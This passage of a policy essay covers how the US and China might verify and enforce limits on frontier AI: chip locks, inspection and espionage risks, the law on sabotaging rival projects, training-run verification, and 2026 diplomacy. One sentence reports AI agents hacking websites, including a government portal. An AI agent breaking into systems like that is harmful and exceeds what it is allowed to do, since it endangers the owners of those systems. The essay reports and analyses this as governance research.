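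This lets the agency's judgement take the place of a finding, and a mistake does much less harm. In the example, switching off the machines of all 135 suspects in response to the intelligence alarm would deprive 95 honest owners of some days of computing. Inspectors could then clear nearly all of them, and their machines could start again. No power plants would be destroyed and nobody would be killed. A government that tampered with the locks would also give a clear warning, much as seizing a plant would have done in 1946.

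The practical objections are serious. Chips already in use have no such lock, and a country could build its own without one. A government that stole either of the other parties' signing keys could go on licensing its own chips. Chinese officials are already suspicious of American hardware that might contain a switch. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in a chip made for the Chinese market, and the company publicly denied that its products contain kill switches. Even a perfect lock would not stop an owner from running a model already copied to unlocked machines. The threat of sabotage would remain to deter anyone from doing that.

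### Inspectors as spies and inspection data as targets

In each of these arrangements, inspectors learn things that would be useful to an attacker. The clearest case of misuse is Iraq. In 1991 the Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. UNSCOM had no intelligence service of its own and borrowed experts and equipment from governments, above all the United States.

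Iraq hid material from the commission, so the inspectors began to listen to the radio traffic of the units they thought were moving it. The security organisations involved also guarded Saddam Hussein. In December 1998 American and British bombing struck buildings that belonged to some of these organisations. The next month, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the listening operation to eavesdrop on them for its own purposes. Rolf Ekéus, the commission's first chairman, said in 2002 that the United States and other countries had tried to use inspections to gather information beyond their mandate, including on Saddam's movements.

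The commission never went back, and its successor hired inspectors as UN employees instead of borrowing them from governments. That would be harder to do for AI, because most people who understand the largest training runs have worked for one of a few companies, nearly all American or Chinese.

Inspecting a large data centre would give away less than inspecting a hidden uranium tunnel, because the data centre's location is already known. But inspectors would still learn which transformers feed the cooling, where the backup lines run, and how long the site could operate without them. An agency could limit what it gives away by reporting only its conclusions, but under MIRI's draft it would pass everything to the United States and China.

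Fear of such leaks also makes a refusal to admit inspectors weaker evidence of cheating. Suppose, as before, that an alarm has put the chance that a state is cheating at 30%, and the state then refuses inspection. If 90% of cheats would refuse but only 30% of honest states would, the refusal raises that chance to 56%. If honest states are so afraid of being bombed that 60% of them would refuse, it rises only to 39%. Threats against inspected countries therefore make it harder to tell whether a state that refuses is cheating or just cautious, and the IAEA is now in roughly this position with Iran.

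Engineers have worked on a partial remedy since the 1990s. The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed a device that could measure a piece of secret plutonium and show inspectors only a green or red light. The host would know that its secrets had stayed inside the device, and the inspectors would know that the piece met the agreed description. Both would have to trust the device, though, and in six years of joint work the three parties never put it into regular use. The AI inspectors that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for are a more ambitious version of the same idea.

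### What the law allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against another state, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that threatening to use force is illegal where using it would be. So a public threat to bomb a data centre is lawful only if the bombing would be.

Many governments accept that a state may defend itself before an attack lands. The usual test comes from an 1841 letter by Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, written after British forces had destroyed the steamer *Caroline* in American waters. It requires the need for self-defence to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General said in 2004 that a state may act against an imminent attack if nothing else would stop it, but should bring a more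 distant danger to the Security Council.

A half-trained model does not fit that test. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", but an act of war in that sense need not be an armed attack under the UN Charter. Their argument is stronger if a recursion really would leave no later chance to act. Even then, the state carrying out the sabotage would have to show that its rival meant to use the resulting AI as a weapon. An accidental loss of control might be just as deadly, but it would not be an attack by any state.

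A treaty alone cannot solve this problem. The African Union's founding act comes closest, because members agreed in advance that the Union could intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. But when the Union's security council voted to send troops to Burundi in 2015, Burundi objected and African leaders declined to send them.

For actions short of force, however, a treaty would change the legal position a good deal. International law lets a state respond to a breach of an obligation owed to it with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal. They must involve no force, be proportionate and aim to bring the other side back into compliance. Building a superintelligence in 2026 breaches no treaty, so a cyberattack on the project cannot be justified as a countermeasure. If both countries had agreed to a limit and inspectors found that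 one had exceeded it, slowing its training run by cyber means might qualify. The other state would normally have to demand compliance first, which rules out most secret sabotage. This favours open, reversible steps on the escalation ladder. Using an off-switch that both sides had accepted in advance would hardly need this justification.

### What verification tools could do in 2026

Counting chips is the most developed task. Inspectors can count and seal them as they do centrifuges, then compare the total with customs records and the site's power use. Checking a chip's location from a distance is also feasible. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a query within two milliseconds must be within about 300 kilometres of the sender. Nvidia said in late 2025 that it was building optional software to do this.

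Verifying a declared training run is harder. In one proposed method, the developer keeps copies of the model saved during training and a record of the data used between them. Inspectors repeat a random stretch of the training on a computer they trust and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. A match shows that the developer did the training it declared. To rule out a second, undeclared run, the inspectors must also account for what the chips did the rest of the time. With this method, inspectors could also see the model itself unless the trusted computer prevents this.

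Recognising automated research is even harder, because it can run on the same chips as ordinary services. Limiting the connections between groups of chips might stop a site from training a large model, but would do little to stop thousands of separate agents from doing research. The red line that MAIM proposes is therefore the hardest one to check with verification tools.

The institutions are not ready either. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an American executive order of June 2026 that starts a classified process for evaluating AI, mostly for cyber risks. The process remains voluntary, contested and incomplete. China has many ministries and agencies with an interest in the subject, but none is clearly empowered to evaluate the most advanced models. Inspectors from either country would have trouble finding a counterpart in the other with the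 authority to answer them.

American companies are starting to accept outside checks at home. Six firms that signed the White House's AI accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These auditors may develop skills that an international agency would need, but the companies choose and pay them, and no Chinese firm has signed.

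### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments had tried to talk about AI before, in Geneva in 2024. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation there, told NPR that his side took the task seriously and the Chinese side "decided to play for geopolitical advantage" (*How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*, WVIA, 2026). This is one participant's account. Center also thinks that more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously and that China's leadership speaks about them a little more openly.

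Officials met again in September 2026, just before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents, and Beijing confirmed both the next day. The two texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the American one says "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

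Such a channel would be useful even to governments that threaten each other's projects. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites a question the researcher Christopher LaRoche raised after OpenAI's agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal. If similar agents broke into sensitive Chinese or American systems, how would one government assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way? Under MAIM, a government that had deliberately sabotaged a rival's training run could also use the channel to call it an accident. The US and Chinese governments had not defined an "incident" or said who would answer the call.

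Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how it will work in practice.

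Three days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its rules on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres. Such controls push Chinese developers towards hardware that American inspectors would know less about. The presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Since September they have produced one unwritten promise about weapons and some plans for further talks, but nothing that limits the development of AI or lets anyone inspect it.

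### Whether there could be a treaty

Few specialists expect an AI treaty soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The Center for American Progress urged both sides to use the September talks to discuss the risk of losing control of AI, but warned against expecting the talks to produce a treaty.

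Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed leading arms control negotiators for *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty*. Discussing it with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, Jeremie Harris called a treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate must ratify it. That takes two-thirds of the senators voting, and the Senate has not approved a nuclear arms treaty since 2010. He also said that the technology to verify a Chinese slowdown with confidence does not exist yet.

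The Senate is a smaller obstacle than this suggests, because arms agreements don't have to be treaties. The 1972 agreement that froze American and Soviet missile numbers passed Congress by ordinary majorities, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran never went to the Senate as a treaty. Such agreements are easier to leave, as the United States showed when it left the Iran deal in 2018, so they would depend even more on each side's ability to see what the other was doing.

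Some American analysts don't want verifiable limits. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* favours continuous talks and voluntary norms, and argues that negotiators should avoid binding commitments and verifiable metrics "at all costs". NIPP (2026), a hawkish think tank, argues that China wants arms control because American firms would obey a treaty while the Communist Party made sure that Chinese firms did not. If that is right, it is a strong argument against an unverified agreement, and debate about a verified one should focus on the inspector's error rates. China would have to open some sites to inspectors it could not steer, and it would ask the same of the United States.

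The Harrises instead expect an agreement to follow an AI accident that kills many people. Trump would then deal directly with Xi and would need to make sure that China had stopped. They want the United States to have its means of enforcement ready by then. Asked whether it should also prepare bombs for data centres, Jeremie Harris answered that "certain things don't have to be said", and said he disagreed with Yudkowsky on this. An unspoken threat avoids a diplomatic row and perhaps a breach of Article 2(4), but a rival learns little about what would provoke an attack.

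Presidents negotiating in the weeks after a disaster would have to rely on the inspection tools that already existed. In his review of the debate, Delaney argues that whether any standoff lasts for years "depends crucially on verification", because a government that cannot check its rival is under pressure to cheat first. He recommends verification research both to people who favour MAIM and to those who would rather the United States race ahead.
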